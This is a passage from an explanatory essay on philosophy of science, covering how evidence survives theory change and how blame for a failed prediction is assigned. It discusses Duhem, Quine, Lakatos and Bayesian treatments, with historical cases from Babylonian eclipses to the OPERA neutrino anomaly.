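According to McEvoy, people who used the test to judge the healthiness of air in different places never settled on a standard procedure or got uniform results, and they had mostly given it up by the end of the 1780s. But a difference in procedure could lead two believers in phlogiston to different results as easily as it could Priestley and Lavoisier.

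Priestley and Lavoisier agreed on the readings, but Priestley never accepted Lavoisier's theory. Kuhn could fairly say he would have expected this. His claim that the data themselves change is harder to defend, at least for the water levels. His later, narrower version of incommensurability fits much better, because both men could read a mark on a tube even if "phlogiston" has no exact translation into Lavoisier's chemistry.

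### Old eclipses and the length of the day

Priestley and Lavoisier had met in Paris and could ask each other what they had done. No one can now question the Babylonian astronomers who recorded eclipses on clay tablets from the eighth century BC onward. They wanted the records for astrological predictions, but the tablets are still some of the best evidence of how the earth's rotation has changed.

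In *Measurement of the Earth's rotation*, Stephenson, Morrison and Hohenkerk (2016) analysed 180 Babylonian eclipse timings, along with later ones from China, Greece and the Arab world. The Babylonians usually timed an eclipse from sunrise or sunset, probably with a water clock, and after about 560 BC they gave the interval to the nearest four minutes. Astronomers can now use the theory of gravity to calculate when an eclipse took place, as measured by a perfectly steady clock. The recorded interval shows how far the earth had turned by then, because sunrise and sunset depend on which way Babylon was facing. Any difference between the calculated time and the time given by the earth's rotation must have built up as that rotation slowed.

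The day lengthens by only a couple of thousandths of a second per century, but the lag accumulates. If the day grows by r seconds per century, the total lag in seconds is roughly

½ × r × 36,525 × t²,

where 36,525 is the number of days in a century and t is the number of centuries before about 1820, when the day was exactly 86,400 seconds long. The friction of the tides should lengthen the day by 2.3 milliseconds per century, which gives a lag of about 6.3 hours for an eclipse in 500 BC. The rate that Stephenson and colleagues found was 1.8 milliseconds, which gives about 4.9 hours. The better Babylonian timings scatter by around 16 minutes, so even a water clock was good enough to tell these rates apart. The *Addendum 2020 to 'Measurement of the Earth's rotation'* added more historical eclipses and found a slightly larger gap, with the earth slowing at about 72% of the rate that the tides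 predict.

Something must be partly offsetting the tides, and geophysicists suspect the slow rebound of land after the ice age and the coupling between the earth's core and mantle. The eclipse results help them test these ideas. The results depend on the theory of gravity, tables for converting Babylonian dates and a decision about what counts as sunset, but not on any theory of the earth's interior. Stephenson and colleagues also left out a total eclipse that other scholars had dated to 10 BC. The tablet's date is missing, and those scholars had restored it by assuming how far the earth's rotation had lagged, which is what Stephenson and colleagues wanted to measure.

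### Unwinding a result

Nora Boyd, in *Evidence Enriched* (2018), proposes a general account of how results can remain usable after a change of theory. On her account, the evidence includes the original records, all the intermediate results, and a description of how investigators collected and processed the data, as well as the final number. For the age of a volcanic rock, this would include who picked the rock up and where, which instrument measured it, how the laboratory corrected for argon from the air, and which assumptions the formula for the age relies on. A scientist who rejects one of these assumptions can return to the last stage before it was used and reprocess the data from there.

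Boyd calls a result well-adapted to a theory if every assumption built into it is compatible with that theory, or if replacing the incompatible ones would not change the verdict. The second condition covers Albert Michelson's search for signs of the earth's motion through the ether, a medium that physicists thought carried light. He used simplified optics that contradicted the ether theory itself, but the correct optics would have changed his prediction by much less than his instrument could detect.

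Chinese records of new stars are a harder case than Priestley's water levels, because the old categories cut across the modern ones. Chinese astronomers distinguished broom stars, which had tails, from rayed stars, which were mostly comets without visible tails, and from guest stars. The exploding stars, or supernovae, of 1006 and 1054 were guest stars, but so were more than twenty objects that moved across the sky, so "guest star" doesn't just mean "supernova". Astronomers have to use other details in the record, such as whether the object moved and how long it stayed visible. From such details, historians have worked out that the supernova of 1054 disappeared from view on 6 April 1056, a date that helps astronomers model how supernovae develop. The old and modern categories do lack a common measure, but astronomers can still use the records because the Chinese observers wrote down more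 than the category.

Boyd also uses the proposal to deal with results that contradict each other. In 1929 Edwin Hubble put the expansion rate of the universe at roughly 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a unit of distance, about 3.26 million light-years), and data from the Planck satellite later gave 67.8. Boyd points out that the two figures don't conflict if each is stated with its assumptions, because "if x, then p" is consistent with "if y, then not p". This is true, but that kind of consistency is worth little, since anyone could protect any result in the same way. Astronomers still had to find out which assumptions were false, and a good record only helps them work out where to look.

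### Data that nobody collected

Researchers can check how a result was derived only as far back as its records go. Ptolemy quoted several Babylonian eclipse timings that he or an earlier astronomer had access to. These timings survive only as conversions into Greek hours, and nobody can check the conversions because the original tablets are lost. Stephenson and colleagues therefore kept them as a separate set.

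Kuhn's point about the two lists of measurements still holds here. Theory affects which data people collect, and no later theory can recover data they never collected. If Aristotelians had filled books with their own measurements of swinging stones, nobody could use those measurements to calculate the time per swing. That loss would hardly matter, because anyone can hang up another stone. Missing data matter much more when the event was unique or the experiment was expensive.

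Particle physicists came close to a loss of the second kind. Boyd describes an experiment with neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter. Its designers followed a rule of thumb that a neutrino always turns into a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, when it interacts through the weak force, so they planned to record an event only if it produced a muon. The equipment would have discarded every event in which the neutrino remained a neutrino. The physicists noticed the problem in time and changed the design, and the experiment eventually discovered these "neutral current" events. Boyd argues that the original design would still have produced sound evidence, as long as its records made clear that it couldn't detect neutral currents. With those records, later physicists could have avoided a false conclusion, but they couldn't have recovered the discarded events.

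Kuhn notes that Western astronomers first saw change in the supposedly unchanging heavens in the half-century after Copernicus. The Chinese, whose beliefs allowed for such change, had recorded new stars much earlier, and sunspots centuries before Galileo. Kuhn doubts that this was an accident. Astronomers can't repeat eleventh-century observations, so they rely on a Chinese record for the date on which the supernova of 1054 faded.

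## Can an experiment test one hypothesis alone?

Priestley and Lavoisier agreed about how far the water rose in the tube, but Priestley still believed in phlogiston. Agreeing on a result doesn't settle which belief it counts against, because people rarely derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. If the patient still had a fever on the second morning, the doctor could give up the diagnosis or suspect that the patient hadn't swallowed the pills.

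Duhem gave this problem its classic form. If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ jointly predict an observation O, and O turns out false, logic alone can't establish which of them is false. With four auxiliary assumptions, there are 31 combinations of the five statements that could be the false ones, and H is true in 15 of them. Anyone who concludes that H is false is therefore relying on all four auxiliary assumptions being true. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to work out from the symptoms which organ is at fault, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

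### Wiener's missing bands

Most nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a vibration of the ether at right angles to the ray. In polarised light the vibration keeps to one direction, but nobody could observe that direction. By experiment, physicists could identify only a "plane of polarisation", for instance from the way light reflects off glass. Augustin Fresnel held that the ether vibrates at right angles to this plane, and Franz Neumann that it vibrates within it. Darrigol (2012), in *Poincaré’s Light*, lists seven theories of the ether on Fresnel's side and five on Neumann's.

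In 1890 the German physicist Otto Wiener tried to settle the question with photography. Light reflected from a mirror overlaps with the incoming light and can form a stationary pattern. Skulls in the Stars' *Classic Science Paper* (2008) describes how Wiener put a thin, transparent photographic plate into such a pattern, at an angle to the mirror. In the version that Duhem discusses, the light struck the reflecting surface at 45°, so the two beams crossed at right angles, and its plane of polarisation was perpendicular to the plane containing both beams. If Neumann was right, the ether would vibrate along the same line in both beams. The vibrations would reinforce each other in some layers and cancel in others, leaving light and dark bands on the plate. If Fresnel was right, the vibrations would be at right angles and couldn't cancel, so there would be no bands. Wiener found no bands and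 concluded that Neumann was wrong.

Duhem pointed out that Wiener had made other assumptions, including that the darkening of the plate indicates the intensity of the light and that this intensity depends on the average energy of the ether's motion. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis fits Wiener's result if the second assumption is changed. A vibrating medium also stores energy when deformed, as a stretched spring does. Where the beams cross at right angles, Neumann's ether would move more in some layers than in others, but its average stored energy would be the same everywhere. If the plate responds to stored energy, Neumann's hypothesis predicts no bands either.

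Although Poincaré denied that Wiener's experiment was decisive, he thought the other available evidence favoured Fresnel over Neumann. His *Sur la réflexion métallique* (1891) set out two full groups of hypotheses, both of which could account for the way metals reflect light of a single colour. Fresnel's group gave the ether the same elasticity everywhere, and had metals absorb light through a resistance proportional to the speed of the ether's molecules. Neumann's group, which Poincaré thought more complicated, gave the ether the same density everywhere, and a resistance like the internal friction of a liquid.

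By then physicists were losing interest in how the ether moved. Heinrich Hertz had produced electromagnetic waves in 1888, which made James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light much more plausible. In Maxwell's theory, light consists of an electric and a magnetic field at right angles to each other, so something oscillates in each of the disputed directions. According to Skulls in the Stars, nobody knew in 1890 which of the two fields acts on a photographic plate. Wiener's result bears directly on that question, and Poincaré had said that this kind of assumption could be changed.

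### The greenish spot

Duhem's other case was a famous test of whether light consists of particles or waves. On Newton's theory, water attracts particles of light and speeds them up. On the wave theory, light slows down in water. Both theories explain why light bends as it enters water, but given the amount of bending, light should travel in water at about 4/3 of its speed in air on Newton's theory and about 3/4 on the wave theory. In 1838 François Arago proposed an experiment that he said would decide between the theories unambiguously. Léon Foucault carried out a version in 1850, as did Hippolyte Fizeau and his collaborator Breguet.

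Cassini (2015), in *Una reivindicación de los experimentos cruciales*, describes the design of Foucault's experiment. One beam of light passes through air and another through water, and both meet a mirror spinning hundreds of times a second. The beam that takes longer arrives when the mirror has turned further, so its image lands further to one side. Through a magnifying glass, Foucault saw a colourless spot of light and, to its right, a greenish one from the beam that had gone through water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out that, without further assumptions, this observation doesn't even show anything about the speed of light.

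Fizeau and Breguet used the two predicted speeds to choose the path lengths for their test. They first made the path through water 4/3 as long as the path through air. The particle theory then predicted that both beams would take the same time and their images would line up, while the wave theory predicted that the light in water would take 16/9 as long as the light in air. The image from the water beam shifted nearly twice as far as the image from the air beam. They then made the water path 3/4 as long as the air path, so that the wave theory predicted equal times, and found no difference however fast the mirror turned.

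A crucial experiment, in Francis Bacon's sense, eliminates every hypothesis but one and so proves the one that remains. Duhem denied that physics has any. Foucault's result contradicted Newton's system as a whole, including its assumptions about how water acts on particles of light. Duhem thought physicists could have kept the particles and changed those assumptions if they had considered it worth the trouble. Even a proof that light isn't made of particles would not have proved that it is a wave in the ether, because light might be something nobody had thought of (the problem of equally supported rivals).

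The history of optics supports Duhem on the first point. Morizot (2023), in *De l'impossibilité de l'expérience cruciale en physique*, reviews four views of light from 1637 to 1801 and finds for each view at least two authors who reached opposite conclusions about light's speed in water. René Descartes thought light was a pressure passed on instantly through a medium, but he held that it passes more easily through denser materials. He had written the second idea in a notebook by about 1621, apparently before he knew the law of refraction. Morizot concludes that people's expectations about the speed usually depended less on what they thought light was than on how they thought it interacted with matter.

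Cassini accepts that the experiment didn't refute the particle hypothesis by itself, but thinks Duhem was wrong to say that it wasn't crucial. Its design relied on mechanics and the geometry of light rays, which both sides accepted. Both sides could also accept the result, that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Physicists have abandoned the ether and now describe light in terms of photons, but they still accept the result. Cassini calls an experiment crucial if it tests the predictions of rival theories at the same time, and successful if it supports one theoretical system and counts against the other. Even a successful one doesn't have to make anyone abandon the losing system. For example, a proton moving at 99% of the speed of light has about seven times the momentum that Newton's mechanics gives it, but engineers still use Newton's mechanics for slower objects.

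Cassini also argues that Foucault already understood Duhem's point, because Foucault said that the opposite result would not necessarily have overthrown the wave theory. Physicists could have given the ether whatever properties they needed. But Foucault said this about a result he hadn't obtained, and he called his actual result completely decisive.

Cassini's reply answers the charge that the result depended on the theory under test. Someone who believed that light consists of particles could look at the two spots, accept the comparison of speeds, and admit that something in Newton's optics had to change. They would still have to decide what to change, which is Duhem's problem.

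### Duhem's limits and his "good sense"

Duhem confined his thesis to physics and to sciences that borrow its theories. He contrasted a physicist with a physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves control movement and the back roots carry sensation. If the physiologist cuts a front root, part of the body should stop moving but keep its feeling. Duhem thought the physiologist could set the theory aside while recording the result, but that a physicist could not.

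Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, agrees that the thesis needs a limit but argues that the limit doesn't coincide with the boundary of physics. Kepler's first law says that planets move in ellipses, and enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute it. Newton's first law, that a body keeps a constant velocity unless a force acts on it, can't be refuted in the same way, because if a body speeds up for no visible reason, someone can always suppose that an unseen force is acting. Kepler's law is somewhat harder to refute than Gillies suggests, because astronomers see only a planet's direction from a moving earth and have to calculate its position. The two laws seem to differ in degree, by how many auxiliary assumptions their tests need and how doubtful those assumptions are.

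Some hypotheses cannot be tested alone. Duhem's example was a law of chemistry, which says that when the same elements form different compounds, their proportions by mass differ by ratios of whole numbers. Suppose a chemist measures a ratio of 2.003. The true ratio might be 2 to 1 or 2,003 to 1,000, and both are ratios of whole numbers. No measurement, however precise, can contradict the law, because some pair of whole numbers will always fit the result.

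Poincaré made a related argument that experiments cannot refute the principles of mechanics because physicists use them as definitions. Duhem replied that physicists can still abandon such principles along with the theories built on them. For thousands of years, for example, people assumed that light travels in straight lines, and surveyors and carpenters used light to check whether things were straight. When light spread around obstacles, physicists at first blamed experimental error, but they eventually gave up the principle and rebuilt optics without it.

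Duhem held that when logic doesn't settle whether to give up a hypothesis, scientists must rely on what he called good sense. The French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory for years by adding corrections and extra hypotheses, while Fresnel kept producing experiments that favoured waves. Biot stopped after Foucault's result. Duhem thought Biot could have continued without contradicting himself, but that doing so would have been unreasonable. He admitted that good sense is vague, that it doesn't persuade everyone at the same time, and that vanity about one's own theory interferes with it.

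Gillies accepts Duhem's idea that good sense guides scientists in choosing which hypothesis to give up, but regards it more as a problem to investigate than a solution. Duhem's own judgments illustrate the difficulty. He rejected atoms and Maxwell's electrodynamics, and in 1915 he attacked Einstein's theory of relativity as an offence against common sense and typical of German thought. Good sense therefore does not fully explain how scientists make this choice.

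### Quine's web

The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He attacked the idea that some statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true purely because of what their words mean and so are immune to evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that Quine instead saw a person's beliefs as a web that meets experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, the person has to change something, but could change almost anything, including mathematics or logic.

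Suppose someone believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, walks down it and sees none. The person could make the obvious response and give up the belief, or could decide that they are on a different street, mistaken about what brick looks like, or hallucinating. Quine concluded that anyone can hold any statement true "come what may" by making drastic enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs. He wasn't recommending this. He thought people prefer to disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible and to keep the whole system simple, and he described these preferences as pragmatic.

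Duhem and Quine made different claims, although philosophers often refer to them together as "the Duhem–Quine thesis". Duhem said that physicists test certain hypotheses in groups. Quine said that testing any statement against experience also tests the whole of science. Gillies objects to Quine's claim because the astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus in the 1840s needed many assumptions, but not the assumption that bees collect nectar to make honey. But he sides with Quine about mathematics, because Duhem thought common sense had established Euclid's geometry for good, and Einstein later used a different geometry to explain gravity.

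Quine later moderated his position. In 1975 he wrote that there is a strong presumption in favour of observation statements, which makes it much harder to dismiss an inconvenient sight as a hallucination. By 1990 he held that people test a "critical semantic mass" of claims, large enough to imply something observable, rather than the whole of science. This is closer to Duhem's view, although Quine still applied it to every subject.

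### Whether a rescue exists

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that Quine had not shown that a hypothesis can always be rescued. There are two ways to reconcile H with a failed prediction. The easier way is to drop an auxiliary assumption without replacing it. H then no longer implies O, so the contradiction disappears, but H may no longer imply anything about the experiment. The harder way is to find a new assumption, A′, that, together with H, implies the observed result.

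A′ also has to be non-trivial. If O′ is the actual observation, anyone can choose "if H is true, then O′" as the new assumption, and H will then imply O′. This works for every hypothesis and observation, and it explains nothing. Poincaré's suggestion about stored energy was a real replacement because it was a claim about how light acts on a photographic plate. Grünbaum argued that no general proof guarantees such a replacement for every hypothesis and failed prediction.

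Larry Laudan reports in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that Quine, in a letter to Grünbaum, conceded that the thesis was untenable unless taken trivially. Quine said he had used it only to argue that meaning belongs to large groups of sentences and not to single ones. Duhem's argument survives better because it needs only the claim that a failed prediction doesn't by itself prove H false, which remains true even if nobody has yet found a good A′. Nothing guarantees that a rescue exists, but it is very hard to prove that none does.

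### Whether a rescue would be reasonable

Laudan argued that even if a theory could always be saved from contrary evidence, that wouldn't show much. A theory can be logically compatible with the evidence, imply it, explain it, or be supported by it, and these are four different relations. Dropping an auxiliary assumption to save a theory achieves only the first, and may lose whatever else the assumption helped to explain, along with the support those explanations gave. If compatibility were enough, Laudan said, it would be as reasonable to believe the earth is flat as to believe it is a slightly flattened sphere. In his view, Quine had shown at most that people can keep any belief, which was already known.

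Laudan was partly attacking sociologists and philosophers who had used Quine to argue that social interests must settle what scientists believe, since evidence doesn't. That argument works only if the rules of good scientific reasoning leave every option equally defensible, but Quine had examined only one rule, which is to reject theories that make false predictions.

In partial defense of Quine, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rules Laudan relies on, such as preferring theories that explain more, are themselves beliefs in the web. A person could in principle revise them too, and the revised web might look reasonable by its own rules. Laudan can't use the current rules to reject such a revision, because Quine was asking why people keep those rules. But the encyclopedia also says this doesn't show that social interests settle what the evidence leaves open.

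This defence matters most when people disagree about what counts as good reasoning, but scientists in a particular dispute often roughly agree about that. Poincaré showed that Wiener's experiment did not logically refute Neumann's hypothesis, but he still preferred Fresnel's, partly because it needed simpler assumptions about how metals absorb light. A supporter of Neumann could have questioned whether simplicity is a guide to truth, but would then have had to defend some other way of choosing between theories of light.

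## How is the blame for a failed prediction assigned?

By the early 1840s, Uranus had drifted from the path astronomers had calculated for it using Newton's theory of gravity. They had included the pull of only the other known planets, which meant assuming there were no more. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity weakened differently at great distances from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in England each kept Newton's law, supposed there was an eighth planet, and worked out where it would have to be. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin searched near the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune less than a degree from it.

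In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the sun moves slowly round the sun, and it was moving about a hundredth of a degree per century further than the pull of the known planets could explain. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor said he had watched a small planet cross the sun, and Le Verrier believed him. Astronomers looked for this planet, Vulcan, for decades and never found it. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the theory instead. Mercury's orbit would match the observations if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2, but this change turned out to conflict with the motion of the moon. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity.

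Duhem thought that scientists' good sense would guide them in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Neptune and Vulcan show how little good sense helps. Le Verrier presumably had as much good sense in 1859 as in 1846, and he responded to the two failures in the same way.

### Popper and Lakatos on saving a theory

In 1934 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed a rule for such rescues. Scientists may add an auxiliary assumption to save a theory only if it makes the whole system easier to test. An eighth planet passes because anyone with a good telescope can look for it, and Vulcan passes because astronomers could look for it during eclipses or as a dot crossing the sun. A planet made of something that no instrument could detect would fail. An astronomer in 1860 could have used Popper's rule to identify an evasion, but not to determine whether Vulcan existed.

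The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that critics should judge a series of changes, not just one. On his account, scientists who share a research programme protect a "hard core" of central claims, such as Newton's laws, and adjust the auxiliary assumptions around it. As *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains, Lakatos distinguished between programmes in which scientists develop these assumptions progressively and degenerate ones in which they use them only to shield the core from data. A progressive change makes new predictions, at least some of which come true.

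Lakatos imagined a physicist who finds a planet straying from its predicted path. The physicist proposes an unseen planet. When no telescope finds it, the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it, and when a satellite finds no dust, that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each suggestion can be tested, and physicists would celebrate any that succeeded as a triumph for Newton's theory, but none of the failures counts as a refutation of it. Something a little like this happened with Mercury. In 1906, long after most astronomers had given up on Vulcan, the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger attributed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to thin dust around the sun and chose a density that matched the observations.

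Lakatos didn't say how long scientists should wait for a programme to recover. He also conceded, as Mayo (1996) notes in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, that scientists can defend any hard core progressively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos and Feyerabend both suggested that a programme's success depends largely on its supporters' talent, resolve and resources. Lakatos's test therefore works much better in hindsight than during a dispute.

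### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and use Bayes' theorem to update them on new evidence. A claim's probability before the evidence is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. When a prediction fails, the theory under test and an auxiliary assumption can both lose probability, and the theorem gives the amounts, so nobody has to choose which one to reject.

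The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who defended this approach in a 1989 book, used an example from chemistry. In 1815 the English physician William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists then measured chlorine's atomic weight as 35.83. Let T be Prout's hypothesis, and let A be the assumption that the chemists' methods and samples were good enough. Suppose a chemist gives T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, and thinks the truth of one has no bearing on the other.

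The chemist also has to judge how probable the reading of 35.83 was in each case. If T and A are both true, that reading was impossible. If T is false, the two digits after the decimal point could be anything from 00 to 99, so the probability of .83 is about 0.01. If T is true but the methods are bad, the probability can only be guessed, and Howson and Urbach use 0.02.

| | Prior probability | Probability of the reading | Product |
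|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| T false, A true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| T false, A false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The products add up to 0.0082. T is true in only one of the cases that could have produced the reading, so its posterior is 0.0072 ÷ 0.0082, or about 0.88. The posterior of A is 0.0006 ÷ 0.0082, or about 0.07. The chemist should therefore keep believing Prout and stop trusting the measurement.

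If the chemist starts with the priors reversed, 0.6 for T and 0.9 for A, the same reading lowers the probability of Prout's hypothesis far more. T falls to about 0.23, while A falls only to about 0.69.

A theory that survives one failure easily may not survive many. Suppose that the first chemist measures ten elements and gets a fractional weight every time. Suppose also that each measurement uses a different method, that the chemist gives each method the same prior of 0.6, and that the methods go wrong independently of one another. The odds on T (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) start at 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Each failure multiplies them by

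(0.4 × 0.02) ÷ 0.01 = 0.8.

After ten failures, the odds on Prout's hypothesis are 9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.97, a probability of about 0.49. The chemist could reasonably blame the method for any one failure, but could not blame it for all ten and remain as confident in the hypothesis. If all ten measurements depended on the same assumption, the calculation would be different, because one error could explain every failure.

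That is roughly what happened to Prout's hypothesis. Chemists had assumed that all the atoms in a pure sample of an element weigh the same. In the early twentieth century, physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, which average about 35.45, so better purification could never have produced a whole number.

Bayesians can also explain why scientists distrust assumptions tailored to save a theory, such as Seeliger's dust. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) treats a theory and its auxiliary assumptions as one composite model and scores it by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gave to the actual data, averaged over all the values its adjustable quantities could have taken. A model with dust of adjustable density would have fitted many different orbits for Mercury, so it gave each one a low probability, and fitting the actual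 orbit does little to support it. The paper presents this as a quantitative basis for Lakatos's distinction. The approach works well for Neptune, because the position Le Verrier calculated limited the prediction to a tiny part of the sky.

### A moon that seemed to speed up

The philosopher Jon Dorling had introduced this kind of calculation in 1979, with a case from astronomy. Records of ancient eclipses suggested that the moon was very slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated from Newton's theory that it should speed up by about the observed amount, and astronomers considered this a triumph. In the 1850s Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. With the mistake corrected, Newton's theory explained only about half of the effect.

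Astronomers lost hardly any confidence in Newton. Instead, they gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too weak to alter the earth's rotation noticeably. A slower rotation makes each day longer, so the moon appears to travel further in a day. Astronomers now measure this slowing from Babylonian eclipse records. Dorling asked whether the earlier astronomers had been dogmatic, since they treated agreement with the data as strong support for Newton but disagreement with the same data as a minor embarrassment.

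Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption that the tides were negligible a prior of 0.6. Dorling also estimated that, if the assumption were true, only about 2% of a typical astronomer's belief in rival theories went to ones that predicted roughly the right increase in the moon's speed. Most rivals predicted no lasting change in speed, and the rest tended to predict one that was far too large. On these figures, the moon's observed speed-up lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.897 and that of the assumption about the tides from 0.6 to 0.003.

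In a follow-up, *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), Dorling swapped the two priors. Newton's theory fell from 0.6 to 0.56, and the assumption about the tides from 0.9 to 0.067. The assumption still took nearly all the blame although it started as the more probable of the two, the opposite of what happened with chlorine. The cases differ because, if Prout was wrong, a weight of 35.83 would be unsurprising even with perfect chemical methods, whereas if Newton was wrong, the moon's motion would still be very hard to explain without some slowing of the earth. Dorling concluded that the less probable claim does not always lose more probability, because it matters more how well the alternatives to each claim predict the result.

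The same reasoning can count heavily against a theory. Dorling's example is Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Living standards rose, which was likely under nearly every rival theory, so Marx's followers could not protect his theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption.

A failed prediction can even support the theory that produced it. If the chance of reading 35.83 when Prout is right and the methods are bad were 0.03 and not 0.02, Prout's hypothesis would rise from 0.9 to about 0.92. Dorling's real case is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, in which an iron cylinder turns slightly when someone magnetises it. Einstein expected this because he thought that tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The size of the effect was wrong by a factor of two, but hardly anyone who rejected the currents had a reason to expect the cylinder to turn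 at all. (Einstein and de Haas themselves reported the predicted size in 1915, and other experimenters found the factor of two soon afterwards.)

### Where do the probabilities come from?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks these calculations describe a decision about blame without justifying it. Swapping T and A throughout Dorling's calculation, including in the judgments about rivals, puts the blame on Newton's theory just as firmly. Duhem's problem was how to find out which claim is false, and Mayo argues that it returns as the problem of justifying the probabilities. Howson and Urbach argued that the Bayesian model is essentially correct because their calculations fit the history. Mayo replies that this fit doesn't support the model, because the model is flexible enough to fit any historical verdict.

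Dorling checked that fairly large changes in the numbers don't change the verdict on the moon. This answers part of Mayo's objection, because two astronomers with quite different priors would still have blamed the tides. The check doesn't help if they disagree about how well Newton's rivals could explain the moon's motion.

The probability of the evidence if Newton is wrong is the hardest to estimate, because "Newton is wrong" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. In 1859, for example, nobody could have worked out how probable Mercury's orbit was under general relativity. The estimate can greatly affect the result. In the chlorine example, if the chance of the reading when Prout is wrong were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the reading would lower the probability of Prout's hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.42. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* compares Kuhn's normal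 science to learning within a Bayesian model, and scientific revolutions to checking whether the model should be expanded or discarded. Scientists can use Bayes's theorem to update their belief in theories they already have, but not to come up with new ones.

Mayo has another complaint about the figure of 0.003. An astronomer who has only weak evidence that the tides are negligible shouldn't blame Newton's theory when the prediction fails, but it doesn't follow that the tides are responsible. Mayo would have the astronomer suspend judgment until someone has tested the assumption about the tides severely enough to expose any error. Scientists do usually try to run such tests, although Bayesians can reply that scientists need some idea of what is probably wrong to decide what to test first.

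Elliott Sober, in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), also doubts that the priors can be objective. He sees no good way to determine the probability of Newton's theory given that there are seven planets. His alternative uses only the probability of the result under each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary assumption. Suppose a patient tests positive for tuberculosis, and nobody knows which of two companies made the test. One company's test is positive for 997 in 1,000 people with the disease and 2 in 1,000 people without it. For the other company's test, the figures are 990 and 5. The result strongly favours tuberculosis whichever test it was. It provides almost no evidence about which company made the test, and which company it favours depends on whether the patient is ill.

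Sober's example refutes, without using prior probabilities, the claim that evidence must always affect a hypothesis and an auxiliary assumption equally. But the companies could measure their tests' error rates only because they had tried the tests on 2,000 people whose condition they already knew. We can't do the same for Newton's laws, because we would have to count how often Uranus departs from its predicted orbit across many universes, some that obey those laws and some that don't.

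In 2001, Michael Strevens tried to make the Bayesian answer depend on fewer guesses by isolating the effect of learning only that the theory and the auxiliary assumption are not both true. In the chlorine example, this removes the case in which both are true, which had a prior of 0.54, and leaves 0.46. The probability of T then falls to 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.78, and that of A to 0.06 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.13. The calculation requires the priors but not how probable the reading was in each case.

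Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplifies the problem too much. Strevens's figure is the correct posterior only if the result is as probable when the theory is true and the auxiliary assumption false as it is when the theory is false. In the chlorine case it is twice as probable when the theory is true and the assumption false, so the full calculation gives 0.88, not 0.78. Strevens answered that they had misread the proposal, which was to isolate one part of the evidence's effect, not to estimate all of it. That is a fair defence of the formula, but scientists assigning blame need the whole effect. Le Verrier, for example, knew not just that the prediction for Uranus had failed but exactly how the planet had strayed, and he used this to work out where to look for Neptune.

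### Neutrinos that arrived early

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, which Einstein's theory of relativity rules out. The neutrinos came from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and passed through 730 kilometres of rock to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They arrived about 61 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have in a vacuum, a difference about six times the estimated uncertainty.

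Few physicists believed that relativity was wrong. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star had reached the earth about three hours before its light, which had taken longer to escape from the star. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. This evidence wasn't conclusive, because those neutrinos had far less energy than the ones from CERN. But the OPERA result also depended on many auxiliary assumptions about clocks, cables, satellite signals and distances.

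The physicists tested these assumptions separately. CERN's original pulses of particles lasted about 10,500 nanoseconds, so the team had to estimate a given neutrino's departure time statistically. That autumn CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, which made the departure times clear. Twenty neutrinos still arrived about 62 nanoseconds early, so the statistical method had not caused the early arrival. The team then found that an optical fibre carrying the time signal from a satellite receiver to the detector's main clock was not fully plugged in. This delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A clock that ran slightly fast had offset part of the error.

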